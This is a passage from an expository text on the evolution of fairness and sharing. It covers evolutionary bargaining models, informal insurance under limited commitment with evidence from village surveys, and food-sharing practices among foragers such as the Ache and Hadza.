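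The economist Peyton Young, who developed this kind of analysis, applied it in 1993 to bargaining between two separate populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each round, one landlord and one tenant divide a crop under the same rules as for the cake. Each looks at a random sample of the other side's recent demands and makes the demand that would have done best against that sample. Occasionally someone makes a random demand instead. After a while one division becomes customary, and only a run of these random demands can dislodge it.

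Some customs are easier to dislodge than others. Suppose landlords and tenants customarily split equally, a landlord's utility equals his share, and a tenant's utility is the square root of hers. If some landlords start demanding 60% by chance, a tenant who still asks for half risks getting nothing, while one who asks for 40% is sure to get it. Asking for 40% gives her higher expected utility once about 11% of the landlords in her sample demand 60%. If tenants demanded 60% instead, a landlord would keep asking for half until 20% of his sample did so.

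Accidents therefore tend to move the custom in the landlords' favour, until it is equally hard to move in either direction. This happens when the landlords get about two-thirds, which is also the Nash bargain. The people in Young's model reach it without negotiating or knowing anything about each other's utilities. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, found that people still reach the Nash bargain even when some of them work out what the other side is about to demand and reply to that, provided everyone is equally well informed.

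So noise alone leads to the result of hard bargaining, which favours whichever side is bolder or knows more of the past. Young added role swapping, in which people sometimes move from one side to the other. Both sides then come to contain the same mixture of bold and cautious people, so neither gives way more easily, and the only custom that lasts is an equal split.

People in these models want only a larger share. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell (2026) asks whether a person who dislikes inequality for its own sake could compete with them. Two players repeatedly divide ten units, each demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5 and adjusting to the other's past demands. A selfish player values an outcome at the number of units she gets, while a fair-minded player subtracts from that number a fraction of the difference between the two shares. If the fraction is one quarter, getting 2.5 when the other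 player gets 7.5 is worth only 1.25 to her, so she is less willing to settle for it.

Selection in the model depends only on the units people actually receive, yet the fair-minded type takes over from any starting share above zero, under a wide range of assumptions about how selection works. Torsell attributes this to how quickly different pairs learn to make compatible demands and to which demands they learn. Several earlier models of this kind worked only if players could see the type of person they faced. If Torsell is right, selection for material gain alone can produce people who care about more than material gain.

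### When one side moves first

The ultimatum game is a harder test because the proposer has an advantage. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) gave every player two numbers: p, the share she offers as proposer, and q, the smallest share she accepts as responder. Each player was equally likely to be in either role, but offers and demands still evolved to almost nothing.

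A simpler version, with one high offer and one low offer, shows why. In a population of fair players, everyone makes high offers and refuses low ones. A soft player also makes high offers but would accept a low one. Because nobody makes low offers, she does as well as the fair players, and soft players can become common by chance. Once they are common, players who make low offers do well. Role swapping doesn't prevent this, since payoffs in plain money give players no reason ex ante to prefer even splits.

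Reputation makes offers fairer. The full simulations had 100 players, who each proposed and responded about 50 times per generation. A fraction w of the population learned of each accepted offer. Proposers offered either their usual amount, p, or the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted before, whichever was smaller, and one time in ten they tried offering slightly less. When w was zero, p and q, the lowest offer a player would accept, stayed close to zero. As w increased, both approached one half, with q slightly lower, because accepting a low offer now led other players to make low offers too, which made refusing worthwhile.

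Offers stop at one half because Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which p + q is at most 1, meaning that nobody insists on more as a responder than she would keep as a proposer. Without that limit, a very well-informed population can evolve to offer responders nearly everything, because a responder known to be stubborn effectively sets the offer. Reputation explains why responders get more than a tiny share, but the equal split comes from requiring people to treat the two roles alike, which is close to what the model was meant to explain.

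In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) left out reputation and added chance. Their simulations also had 100 players, and at each step one player copied another. A player with average payoff π was copied with a probability proportional to e^(wπ), where w is now the strength of selection. At w = 0.1, a player whose average payoff exceeds another's by the full sum being divided is only about 10% more likely to be copied. With probability u, the copier picked a random strategy instead.

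Over a wide range of settings, mean offers were between 30% and 50% and mean demands between 25% and 40%, roughly as in laboratory experiments. When selection was very strong (w = 100), both fell to about the lowest level available.

A short calculation explains why a population might come to refuse low offers. Suppose mutations are so rare that at most two strategies ever compete, and consider a player who both offers and demands a share x. Against someone who offers and demands less, she refuses the other's offers but has her own accepted. The other person gets x and she gets 1 − x, which is more as long as x is below one half. Being fairer lets her beat more opponents, but by less each time. Averaged over random opponents of the same kind, her lead is

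2x − 3x²,

which is largest at x = 1/3. When mutations are common, many strategies are present at once and it becomes worth offering more than one demands. With N players and Nu above 1, the most common strategy under very weak selection is

p = (1 + Nu) / (4 + 2Nu) and q = 1 / (2 + Nu).

For 100 players and a mutation rate of 3%, that is an offer of 40% and a demand of 20%.

The match with human averages is less impressive than it looks, because random strategies would average one half if payoffs made no difference, so weakening selection is bound to raise offers from zero. Rand and colleagues reply that the most common strategy is also fair, which drift alone would not produce. This is reasonable, but in the limit of weak selection, where the formulas apply, the favoured strategy is only slightly more common than any other. Their simulated offers also vary much more than people's do.

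They tested the idea on 140 online subjects, who played for 40 cents. Subjects who said it was unclear which people around them were successful both offered and demanded more, as the theory predicts when selection is weak. Subjects who thought first impressions were unreliable offered more but didn't demand more, as the theory predicts when mutation is frequent. These are correlations with answers to two survey questions, so they are suggestive at best.

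Noise produces the fairness here. Role swapping isn't needed, since the results for weak selection are the same when proposers and responders are two separate populations.

### Walking away

In a model published in 2011, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard let the responder reject an offer and look for another partner. The proposer in the new pair is again chosen at random. Looking takes time, and the delay multiplies whatever she eventually gets by a factor d. If d is 0.9, for instance, she gets a tenth less than she would have without the delay.

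Suppose everyone else offers p and accepts it. A responder who leaves has an even chance of proposing next time and keeping 1 − p, and an even chance of responding again and getting p. Leaving is therefore worth

d × [½(1 − p) + ½p] = d/2.

The offer p drops out, so whatever other people are doing, she should refuse anything below d/2 and accept anything above it. A proposer who knows this offers d/2 and keeps the rest, since a refusal would leave the proposer with only d/2. As the loss from leaving approaches zero, d approaches 1 and the offer approaches one half.

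The chance of a better role is essential. Suppose a responder who leaves has a probability r of proposing next time. The lowest offer she should accept then satisfies p = d[r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p], which gives

p = dr / (1 − d + 2dr).

| Value left after a delay (d) | Even chance of proposing next | One chance in ten | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 48% | 0% |

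Someone who will always be a responder gains nothing by leaving, however easy it is, because the next proposer can offer her just as little. If leaving is easy, though, even an occasional chance to propose brings her share close to half.

This model is the closest of these to a veil of uncertainty over roles. The responder knows she is in the weak position today, but she really doesn't know which position she would have after walking away. This uncertainty helps her even though her utility has no diminishing returns, because the chance of getting the stronger position makes walking away valuable. The fairness comes from outside options and role swapping together.

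Experiments had seemed to contradict the idea that partner choice leads to fairness, because people competing to be chosen as partners became too generous or too selfish to divide things equally. In *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, Debove, André and Baumard (2015) combined an experiment with simulations and a formal model, and concluded that considering people's outside options resolves the apparent contradiction.

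Outside options also give people who contribute unequally a reason to divide unequally. Suppose two skilled workers produce 4 units together, two unskilled ones produce 2, and a mixed pair produces 3. If similar workers split evenly and anyone can change partners without loss, the skilled worker in a mixed pair can get 2 units elsewhere and the unskilled one can get 1, so they divide their 3 units two to one. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, found that partner choice leads to shares proportional to contributions. They point out that rival models based on noise, spite, empathy or spatial structure equate fairness with equality, and propose testing whether those models can also produce proportional shares. The test is fair because people often think that whoever contributed more should get more.

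DeScioli (2013) objects that if outside options determine what people find fair, supply and demand determine it, yet people often think prices in competitive markets are unfair. When there are many workers for each job, a worker who leaves has poor prospects, so the model implies that a low wage is fair. A defender of the model could reply that people's sense of fairness evolved where prospects were more even, but would then need evidence about those conditions.

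### Taking turns at being lucky

None of these models includes the foragers' reason for sharing, that a bad day harms them more than a good day helps. Schank (2021) includes a version of this reason in *A model of the evolution of equitable offers in n-person dictator games*. In the two-person version, one randomly chosen member of each pair receives food each day and decides how much to give the other, who can't refuse. An agent can reproduce once it has accumulated enough food and enough time has passed since its last birth. If it falls too far behind its expected food intake, it must wait longer before its next birth.

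When everyone follows the same rule, each agent receives as much as it gives on average, so giving makes intake steadier without changing its average. Over 270 daily games, about the length of a pregnancy, luck with roles makes the total intake of agents who keep everything deviate from the average by about 6%. Halving removes that source of variation. A deviation this small can still matter because the model can penalise a shortfall on any day, including early ones when luck has had little time to even out.

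Equal offers evolved in Schank's simulations, but only when agents lived in groups. A stingy agent among sharers benefits from their gifts without giving any, so sharing can spread only if sharers mostly meet other sharers. Groups of sharers had fewer shortages and reproduced faster. Swapping roles made steadier intake possible, and living in groups kept the benefit among sharers. Schank and Miller have since built a version for the ultimatum game.

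### Groups that never change places

In the cake game, the unequal outcome was wasteful because greedy people often met each other and got nothing. Visible marks can prevent this. Suppose the population consists of Blues and Greens, and that when they meet, Blues demand two-thirds and Greens demand one-third. Every such meeting uses up the whole cake. A Green who demands half gets nothing, and a Blue who demands half gets less than two-thirds, so neither has a reason to change. The average payoff is 1/2, the same as under equal division and higher than the 1/3 in the unmarked population.

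Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young simulated this in 1999 with agents who remember past encounters, demand 30%, 50% or 70%, and sometimes choose at random. The agents differed only in a coloured tag that had no inherent significance. In some runs, agents came to split equally with their own colour, while one colour regularly took 70% from the other. This can happen even though no agent is prejudiced or stronger than another, because agents learn what to expect from each colour and an early accident can become a custom. Random choices will eventually overturn the custom, but this can take an extremely long time when there are many agents with long memories.

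In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that real inequalities, such as those between men and women in the division of household work, can arise from no more than this. Social categories help people coordinate when, for example, two people need to do different jobs, but they also make it possible to coordinate on unequal shares.

She also describes how being in a minority can be a disadvantage in itself. If Greens are 10% of the population and people meet at random, a Green meets a Blue nine times out of ten, while a Blue meets a Green only one time in ten. Greens therefore learn how to deal with Blues much faster than Blues learn how to deal with Greens. While demands still vary widely, cautious ones often do best, so the Greens may settle on small demands before the Blues have learned much. The Blues then discover that large demands succeed. With other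 payoffs or starting points, learning fast can be an advantage instead.

In Young's model, landlords and tenants reach an equal split when some of them change roles, and in André and Baumard's model, responders get half because they might propose next time. But hardly anyone moves between groups defined by sex or caste. A person who gets diminishing returns from a larger share, and who might have been born into either group, would prefer the equal convention. Nobody in these populations chooses what to demand from that position, so the preference doesn't affect which convention spreads.

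## Insurance without enforcement: theory and village surveys

Among fishermen who work the same waters, whoever is lucky this month may be unlucky next month, so each has a selfish reason to want a pact to help one another before the boats go out. Keeping the pact is harder. Small-scale fishermen in Senegal have formed groups that rescue members in trouble at sea and help them replace lost equipment. Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Gift-Giving, Quasi-Credit and Reciprocity*, cite the economist Jean-Philippe Platteau's finding that these groups often break down because members who contribute and never need help become frustrated. Such a member may have made a good bargain ex ante, like a householder who insures a house that never burns. But ex post he sees only what he has contributed, and no court will make him stay in the group.

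### How patient the foragers must be

The two foragers with equal odds face the same temptation. If they have been sharing equally and any refusal ends the sharing for good, the lucky one gains 1.17 by refusing tonight but then loses an average of 0.83 a day.

How much the later losses count depends on her *discount factor*, δ, which is the value to her today of one unit of utility due tomorrow. If δ is 0.9, a unit due tomorrow is worth 0.9 and a unit due the day after is worth 0.81. One unit on every future day is worth δ/(1 − δ) in total, so she goes on sharing if

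1.17 ≤ 0.83 × δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 0.586.

The discount factor can also include the risk that the partnership will end for some other reason. A forager who cares about tomorrow as much as today would be just willing to share if, each day, the two had a 59% chance of still being together the next. People who camp together for months should have a much higher chance than that.

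Less patient foragers can still keep to a smaller gift. If the lucky one hands over t units, the condition becomes

4 − √(16 − t) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [½√(16 − t) + ½√t − 2].

At δ = 0.5, the largest gift that satisfies it is 5.76 units. The lucky forager then has a utility of 3.2 and the other has 2.4, an average of 2.8. Refusing to give would raise the lucky forager's utility by 0.8 tonight but lower her discounted future utility by the same amount.

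| Discount factor | Largest fixed gift | Each one's average utility | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 units | 2.20 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 1.87 units | 2.56 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.76 units | 2.80 | 97% |
| 0.586 or more | 8 units | 2.83 | 100% |

Impatience reduces the gift much faster than it reduces the benefit, because a hungry person benefits most from the first mouthfuls. With square-root utility, some gift is possible at any discount factor δ above zero. Kocherlakota (1993) uses the same case in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, with one unit of food instead of 16, to show that full sharing can fail when δ is 0.5.

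These figures assume that each forager can see what the other found, that neither can store food or find another partner, and that a breach ends sharing for good. They depend heavily on the last assumption. If the injured forager forgave the other after one day, the threat would never deter a refusal, since refusing gains 1.17 and losing a day of sharing takes away at most 0.83. Two days of exclusion would deter it only if δ were at least 0.79.

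Yet both would gain by sharing again, so a threat to stop forever is hard to believe. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, point out that the pair can replace it with a return to sharing on the worst terms the offender would accept. The injured party then gets the best terms available and has no reason to renegotiate. Disapproval can also help. At δ = 0.5, the foragers could keep to an equal split if shame or scolding lowered the offender's payoff from refusing by 0.34.

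Unequal skill makes an equal split harder to enforce. If one forager finds the food on a fraction q of days, she keeps to it only if

δ ≥ 0.293 / (1 − q).

That is 0.73 if she succeeds on 60% of days and 0.98 if she succeeds on 70%. She would still prefer the equal split ex ante in both cases, but at 70% almost any impatience would lead her to break it.

### Why help comes to resemble a loan

Economists call this problem *limited commitment*, meaning that people can promise to help but can't bind themselves to do it. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, worked out the best self-enforcing arrangement for two self-interested households with independent incomes. They considered gifts that depend only on current incomes, like the fixed gifts in the table. Later models also let a gift depend on who helped whom in the past.

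This makes no difference for the two foragers. Each day one of them has all the food and needs a reason to share it, so at δ = 0.5 a fixed gift of 5.76 units is already the best they can do. Basing gifts on the past becomes useful when both sides sometimes have the same luck.

Thomas and Worrall give an example with two households that each earn 1,000 in a good year and 500 in a bad one. Each household independently has a one-in-ten chance of a bad year, and the discount factor is about 0.95. When only one has a bad year, the other would have to give it 250 to equalize their incomes. That gift would lower the giver's utility by 0.288, but the future insurance would raise it by only 0.212, so the giver would refuse. The largest fixed gift it would make is 177.

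Now suppose the household that received help pays back about 17 in each later year when both do well, until only one of them again has a bad year. The lucky household is then willing to give 238 because it expects repayment. The repayments do little harm, because households with nearly equal incomes value a little money about equally. The extra help does much more good, because it goes from a household with plenty to one that is short.

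Ligon and colleagues derive a general rule for households with the same attitude to risk. Roughly, each household keeps its previous share of total consumption unless it would then do better by leaving, in which case its share rises by just enough to make it stay. In the example, a household that has just had a bad year eats slightly less than half in the good years that follow, which looks like paying off a debt with no fixed term. If both households have a bad year, the repayment halves. If only one does, a new debt replaces the old one.

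Thomas and Worrall call such help *quasi-credit*. It is a compromise, since households that could enforce their promises would do better with pure gifts. A borrower who has a second bad harvest still owes for the first and may have to cut back, whereas someone who had received a gift would enter the second no worse off than the first.

The theory also shows that annual insurance can require a lot of patience. In a similar example from Ligon and colleagues, with the same odds and losses, no help is possible when the discount factor is below about 0.855. When the economist Pender offered people in the Indian village of Aurepalle 10 kg of rice now or 15 kg in a year, most preferred the 10 kg. According to Thomas and Worrall, this implies a discount factor of at most about two-thirds. If people are that impatient, the fear of losing future help can't by itself support insurance against an occasional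 bad harvest. Affection, social pressure or a sense of duty would have to be part of the reason people help.

### What villagers lend and give

Real arrangements often mix gifts with loans. In Purakkad, a fishing village in Kerala, catches vary greatly from day to day and from team to team. Fishermen who have a bad day borrow without interest from those who have a good one. On average, each fisherman lends, borrows or repays every other day.

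Lund and Fafchamps surveyed 206 households in four rice-farming villages in the northern Philippines. Thomas and Worrall report that during the nine months of the survey, every household gave or received gifts, and most also lent or borrowed. More than 80% of the loans carried no interest, and fewer than 3% had a repayment schedule. Over half the households switched between lending and borrowing with the same partner. In nearly 20% of the loans repaid during the survey, the borrower did not repay in full. The lender called this a default in only one case. In the others, the lender agreed to forgive part of the debt because the borrower was in difficulty.

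Udry reported in 1994 that villagers in northern Nigeria also used loans as insurance, with repayments that depended on how the people involved had fared. Fafchamps argues that reciprocity must depend on circumstances in this way to work as insurance. A strict duty to repay on a fixed date would make a bad year worse for the borrower.

*Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems* (Giroux, McCord and colleagues, 2020) reports a different pattern among 315 farming households in eight communities near Mount Kenya. In the past year, 57% of the households had shared food or other commodities, and respondents described 99.4% of these transfers as permanent. However, the interviewers asked about goods given or received "as support", which may have led people to leave out ordinary loans. A permanent transfer may also create an expectation of help later, even if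 nobody calls it a debt.

Households gave most after the harvest, when their stores were full. Those in drier areas and with lower incomes tended to receive more than they gave. If the same households receive more than they give year after year, mutual insurance can't fully explain the giving, since their partners would do better by leaving. But the survey covered only one year, so it can't distinguish lasting dependence from one bad season. It also counted help from governments and charities along with help from neighbours.

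### Does a household's consumption follow its own income?

In *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, Townsend (1994) looked at how much each household consumed. Consumption reflects all the ways a household might protect itself, including gifts, loans, storing grain, selling a bullock or sending someone to work elsewhere. Counting only gifts and loans would miss the other methods.

If the households of a village insured one another completely, it would be as if they put all their harvests into one pile and each took out a settled share. A household would eat less when the pile was small, but its own bad harvest would matter no more to it than anybody else's. In simplified form, Townsend estimated

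c − c̄ = k + ζ · y,

where c is a household's consumption, c̄ is the village average, y is the household's own income, and k is a constant for that household. Full insurance makes ζ zero. If every household simply ate what it earned, ζ would be one.

The test works only if neighbours' luck differs. Townsend found that incomes within a village move together much less than expected, though development economists had often assumed that everyone in a village does the same work and suffers the same weather. His data covered about 40 households in each of three villages in the dry south of India from 1975 to 1984. The risks were large. In Aurepalle, for example, the typical variation in profits from castor, a major crop, was about as big as the average profit.

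The results came close to full insurance. For total income and crop profits, the highest estimate of ζ was 0.14 and the median was 0.05, so a household that earned 100 rupees less typically consumed about 5 rupees less. Estimates for wages, crafts and livestock were usually higher, with a median of 0.11. Sickness and unemployment had little measurable effect on consumption. Townsend still rejected full insurance statistically, because the effect of income was small but not zero. Other economists also rejected it in Pakistan, Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines, as did Udry in northern Nigeria.

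Some households had much less protection than the average. In Aurepalle, landless households cut their consumption by about 36 rupees for every 100 rupees of lost income, while farmers cut theirs by 4. In the other two villages, the landless were only slightly worse insured than the farmers.

Errors in measuring income could make insurance look better than it is, because consumption doesn't respond to income changes that never happened. Townsend checked for this and found little sign of it in most of his income figures. A low ζ also doesn't prove that neighbours kept a household's consumption steady. Townsend thought credit and gifts absorbed much of the risk, but a household could also keep its consumption steady by borrowing from a moneylender on ordinary terms.

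Ligon and colleagues asked whether limited commitment could explain why insurance is incomplete. They used six years of the same Indian data to compare four models, in which households share nothing, share everything, make fixed self-enforcing gifts, or make gifts that depend on the past. The last model fitted best in all three villages, though in Aurepalle it was only slightly better than the fixed-gift model.

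They also compared changes in each household's share of village income with changes in its share of village consumption. When its income share rose by one percentage point, its consumption share rose by 0.28 points on average in Aurepalle, 0.12 in Shirapur and 0.13 in Kanzara. With parameters chosen to match such changes, the model gives about 0.13 in every village, which is close to the responses in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the response in Aurepalle.

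The fit doesn't rule out other explanations. A household that can hide a good harvest may plead poverty, and neighbours who know this may limit their help. Kocherlakota pointed out that the past affects consumption one way when people can't commit and another way when they can't see each other's incomes, so detailed records could in principle distinguish the two problems. Later research has favoured different explanations in different countries, and both problems may well occur in the same village.

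### When outsiders help

If people share because they fear being left on their own, anything that makes being alone less frightening, such as formal insurance or public relief, can weaken sharing. Suppose the foragers have a discount factor of 0.5, and a relief agency now gives one unit of food each day to whichever of them found nothing, whether or not they still share. Without a pact, each would now average 2.5 instead of 2, so the lucky one has less to lose by refusing to share. The largest fixed gift the pact can sustain falls from 5.76 units to 1.56.

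| Daily relief for the unlucky forager | Largest fixed gift | Each one's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.76 units | 2.80 |
| 1 unit | 1.56 units | 2.70 |
| 4 units | None | 3.00 |

A little free food leaves both foragers worse off on average, because they lose more help from each other than the food provides. A larger amount ends their sharing altogether but still leaves them better off. If their discount factor were above about 0.72, they would keep sharing everything, and even one unit of free food would make them better off.

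Attanasio and Ríos-Rull, whose work Ligon and colleagues discuss, found the same ambiguity in a model of compulsory public insurance. The insurance was against misfortunes that strike everyone at once, which neighbours can't cover for each other, yet it could still reduce private sharing by making it safer to go without partners. The question matters in practice because research on the Indian villages has influenced debates about safety nets around the world, as Morduch (2002) notes in *Consumption Smoothing Across Space*. The forager example shows only that harm is possible. The size of the harm in a real village depends on how patient people are, how they would manage alone, and whether they help each other for other reasons.

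### Sharing luck without sharing wealth

A village can pass the test for full insurance and still be very unequal. If a landlord always eats ten times as much as a labourer, and both cut back by the same proportion in a drought, they pool their risks perfectly. In Townsend's equation, the constant k absorbs any lasting difference between households, so a low ζ indicates that they share risk, however unequal their wealth. In his data, total wealth accounted for 24% to 48% of the differences in these constants when he counted all consumption, but the link disappeared when he counted only grain.

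This is roughly what one would expect if people bargained behind a veil of uncertainty, already knowing what land they had. An impartial observer would also have asked why one household had the land, but nothing in the surveys suggests that villagers insured each other against being born without it. The heir to the good valley could take part in the villagers' insurance, give generously whenever a neighbour's crop failed, and remain as rich as before.

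People in an insurance pact may have fewer divisions to choose among on grounds of fairness than the folk theorem suggests. Each of the equal-odds foragers will leave when lucky unless their fixed daily share has a utility of at least 4 − 2δ, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, both will stay under any division that gives each of them between 4.84 and 11.16 units. At 0.7 the range is 6.76 to 9.24, and at 0.586 only the equal split keeps both in the pact.

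Below that point full sharing is impossible, and Kocherlakota proved that all efficient self-enforcing arrangements between two such people lead to the same long-run pattern, whatever their starting terms. The published version, *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (1996), also concludes that incomplete sharing is always efficient for people who can't commit themselves and aren't patient enough. So a lucky person who gives less than half may be giving all that the arrangement can sustain, and her small gift isn't evidence that she thinks a larger one would be unfair.

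One result from India may reflect something beyond self-interest. The version of the model that best matched changes in consumption predicted much more inequality than Ligon and colleagues found, because richer households consumed less than it implied. A norm that favours the poor could produce this. But the model leaves out saving, and richer households may have saved the income they didn't consume. They also tended to be larger, and larger households can live more cheaply per person.

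The political scientist James Scott thought peasant villages did have such a norm. In his account, villagers recognise a right to subsistence and help each other because they believe it is just. Samuel Popkin replied that if neighbours reliably rescued anyone who fell below subsistence, farmers wouldn't need to avoid risk as carefully as Scott says they do. Thomas and Worrall add that generosity alone doesn't explain why so much help takes the form of loans.

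Both objections count against unlimited generosity, but not against a mixture of motives. Foster and Rosenzweig studied transfers in India and Pakistan and found that the difficulty of enforcing promises substantially limited help, but that concern for others reduced this problem. Lund and Fafchamps found little sign of such concern in the Philippines, even though help there passed mainly through networks of friends and relatives, where one would most expect it.

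## Sharing among foragers and herders

Villagers who grow crops can get through a bad year by storing grain, selling a bullock or borrowing. People who live by hunting have fewer alternatives to sharing, so if sharing is a form of insurance, it should be easiest to recognise among them. They should share most of the food that arrives irregularly and at different times for different people, and less of what everyone can get every day. People should be more likely to get help when they need it. They should share less where they can store food for themselves, and where disasters strike everyone at once, because then nobody has anything to spare.

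Hunters can gain a lot by pooling their meat. According to Gurven, Hill and Kaplan (2002), in *From Forest to Reservation*, an Ache man in eastern Paraguay kills nothing on about 40% of the days he hunts. If four such hunters pooled their meat and their luck was independent, they would all go without on less than 3% of days (0.4⁴). The real gain is probably smaller, since Ache men catch about 60% of their game by hunting together and so often fail on the same days.

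### What the Ache give away

In the early 1980s, the Ache lived at mission settlements but still went on long foraging trips. *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 1985) used observations from these trips to compare five explanations of why adults share food. *Why Do Foragers Share* reports that families gave other families roughly 90% of their game and an average of 60% of their other foods.

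Gurven, Hill and Kaplan later reanalysed the trips with the most systematic records. These trips lasted 10 to 15 days and involved 17 to 48 people. The observers had noted who ate the food and who had acquired it for 5,609 instances of eating.

| Food | Share given to other families |
|---|---|
| Meat | 89% |
| Honey | 87% |
| Palm heart | 73% |
| Palm starch | 70% |
| Fruit | 70% |
| Larvae | 59% |

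There were about seven families on a trip, so a family that kept only an equal share of its meat would give away about 85%. Hunters kept slightly less than an equal share. At the time, they mostly avoided eating their own kills because they believed that a man who did so would lose his ability to hunt.

The ranking fits the insurance account, since success in getting meat depends heavily on luck. But meat and honey also come in large packages, averaging about 6 kilograms, and a family can eat only so much. With foods other than meat, families kept 1,500 to 2,000 calories whether they had brought back a little more than that or as much as 20,000. A family loses little by giving away surplus food, even if it expects nothing in return.

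Sharing where food is predictable is a better test of whether people share as insurance against bad luck. In 1998, the 117 residents of the Arroyo Bandera settlement got about 80% of their calories from crops and only 11% from meat. All of them had access to land and could harvest when they were hungry. In 380 observed food distributions, families gave away 90% of the meat they brought from the forest, 78% of their crops and 75% of the food they bought in shops. Insurance could explain why they shared more of the meat, but the difference is small, and insurance doesn't explain why people would give away most of a crop that their neighbours can also grow. Gurven and colleagues mention that the residents also helped each other clear fields and build houses, so food may have been part of a wider exchange of favours.

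### Storage and distant partners

Evidence from the Kalahari fits the prediction about storage better. The anthropologist Elizabeth Cashdan interpreted reciprocity among the Basarwa of Botswana as insurance against risk. She also described the //Gana, a Kalahari group whose gardens, livestock and stored melons protected them against drought. They were less egalitarian than nearby foragers without such reserves.

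Polly Wiessner studied *hxaro*, a different safeguard among the !Kung. Partners in different camps exchange gifts such as beads over many years. When food runs short in one partner's area, that partner's family can stay near the other. Since a drought can ruin a whole camp at once, a distant partner is more useful in a crisis than another one next door.

Because money stores better than meat, we would expect people to share cash less widely than food, but the evidence is mixed. *Rethinking vulnerability and humanitarian assistance in the pastoral drylands* cites research in refugee camps in northern Uganda, where people shared food aid with their neighbours but gave cash mostly to relatives and close friends. But herders in northern Kenya and southern Ethiopia reported sharing cash aid widely and under the same rules as everything else they owned.

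### Other reasons to share

Anthropologists agree that pooling food evens out what people eat from day to day, but Gurven observes that they disagree about why people do it. Deliberate insurance is one of five competing explanations.

| Explanation | Why the owner gives | What observers should see |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives share the giver's genes | Close relatives get more |
| Tolerated scrounging | Defending surplus food costs more than it is worth | Hungry people get equal shares, whoever they are |
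| Costly signalling | Giving advertises skill or generosity | Foods that are hard to get travel furthest |
| Strict reciprocity | The receiver will repay | Gifts between two families roughly balance |

Any of the four would protect people against bad days, even if nobody gave for that reason. So evidence that sharing reduces risk can't show that people share in order to reduce it. To find out why they share, one has to look at who receives the food and what they do in return.

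Kinship explains less about meat sharing than one might expect. Kaplan and Hill found no relationship between the two among the Ache. *Food Transfers Among Hiwi Foragers of Venezuela* (Gurven, Hill and colleagues, 2000) reports that related households gave each other more meat, but also tended to live closer together.

Tolerated scrounging is harder to dismiss. If a hunter's family is one of seven equally hungry families, and the others press him until all have equal shares, he gives away six-sevenths of his kill, or about 86%, which is close to what Ache hunters gave. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the data on meat and honey fitted both this explanation and reciprocity, with some qualifications. People also sometimes avoid being asked to share. *Contact in context* describes a forest community in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where hunters shared or sold large animals widely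 but often hid small ones when meat was scarce. But Ache foragers often collected far more plant food than their own families would keep. They could have stopped gathering sooner if they expected to lose the surplus to scroungers, so they probably meant to give it away.

Vampire bats offer a comparison that doesn't involve human customs. Wilkinson reported on their food sharing in 1984, and Gerald Carter and his colleagues have since tested it in captivity. In 2013, Carter and Wilkinson reported that the amount of food a bat had received from another predicted how much it gave in return much better than kinship did. In later work, females that had fed more non-relatives lost less support when the experimenters removed one of their main donors. Bats that began as strangers groomed each other before any of them shared blood. These findings suggest that a bat builds up several relationships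 that it can rely on later, but they don't show that bats keep track of what they give and receive.

### Hunters who give more than they get

A forager who succeeds much more often than her partner has no selfish reason to accept an equal split, even before either knows how a hunt will turn out. Hunters of unequal skill often share anyway, which is a problem for the insurance account. Kaplan and Hill found lasting differences in how much individual Ache produced, and inferred that reciprocity among them was not completely balanced. *The Food Sharing Debate*, a case study from Siberia, describes it as common for skilled or lucky hunters to give food regularly to people who never repay them in kind.

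Strict reciprocity poorly describes sharing among the Meriam and the !Kung. Bliege Bird and colleagues (2002) studied the Meriam on one of the Torres Strait islands and found that most sharing between households went in one direction. Lightner, Pisor and Hagen (2023), in *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need*, cite this finding along with observations that the !Kung kept little or no score and seldom punished able-bodied people who ate more than their share.

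Kristen Hawkes proposed in *Showing off* (1991) that men hunt partly to attract attention. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* summarises her later argument about the Hadza of Tanzania. Hadza men pursue big game, which feeds the whole band, although they would succeed much more often with small animals. In *Hadza meat sharing* (2001), Hawkes and her colleagues found that the sharing did not fit reciprocity as a way to reduce risk. A successful hunter doesn't control who gets the meat, so he can't reserve it for people who will repay him. The researchers suggest that he gains a reputation as a desirable neighbour.

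People usually prefer good hunters as mates and partners, as signalling predicts, but they would also prefer them if hunting were simply a good way to feed a family. *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation* (Plana, Pérez and Abeliuk, 2023) reviews field studies and reports only minor support in recent work for signalling as an explanation of who gives food to whom. Reciprocity was an important predictor in most studies, and often the strongest, while kinship, need and living nearby also mattered.

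Longer-term insurance could explain some of the one-way giving, since even the best hunter can get hurt. In 2000, Gurven and three colleagues reported that Ache who produced and shared more than average received more food, from more people, when they were sick or injured. A hunter may therefore give for years without any return and still have made a good bargain ex ante. The finding is also consistent with signalling, because people who help an injured hunter may be responding to his good reputation. It would count against insurance if generous hunters who fell ill got no more help than stingy ones.

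### Osotua: asking without owing

Maasai herders in East Africa have separate words for help and debt, which makes it easier to tell insurance from strict reciprocity. They call a partnership of mutual help *osotua*, literally "umbilical cord". For *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (2007), Cronk interviewed ten men aged 25 to 73 in north central Kenya, and they agreed about almost all the rules of *osotua*.

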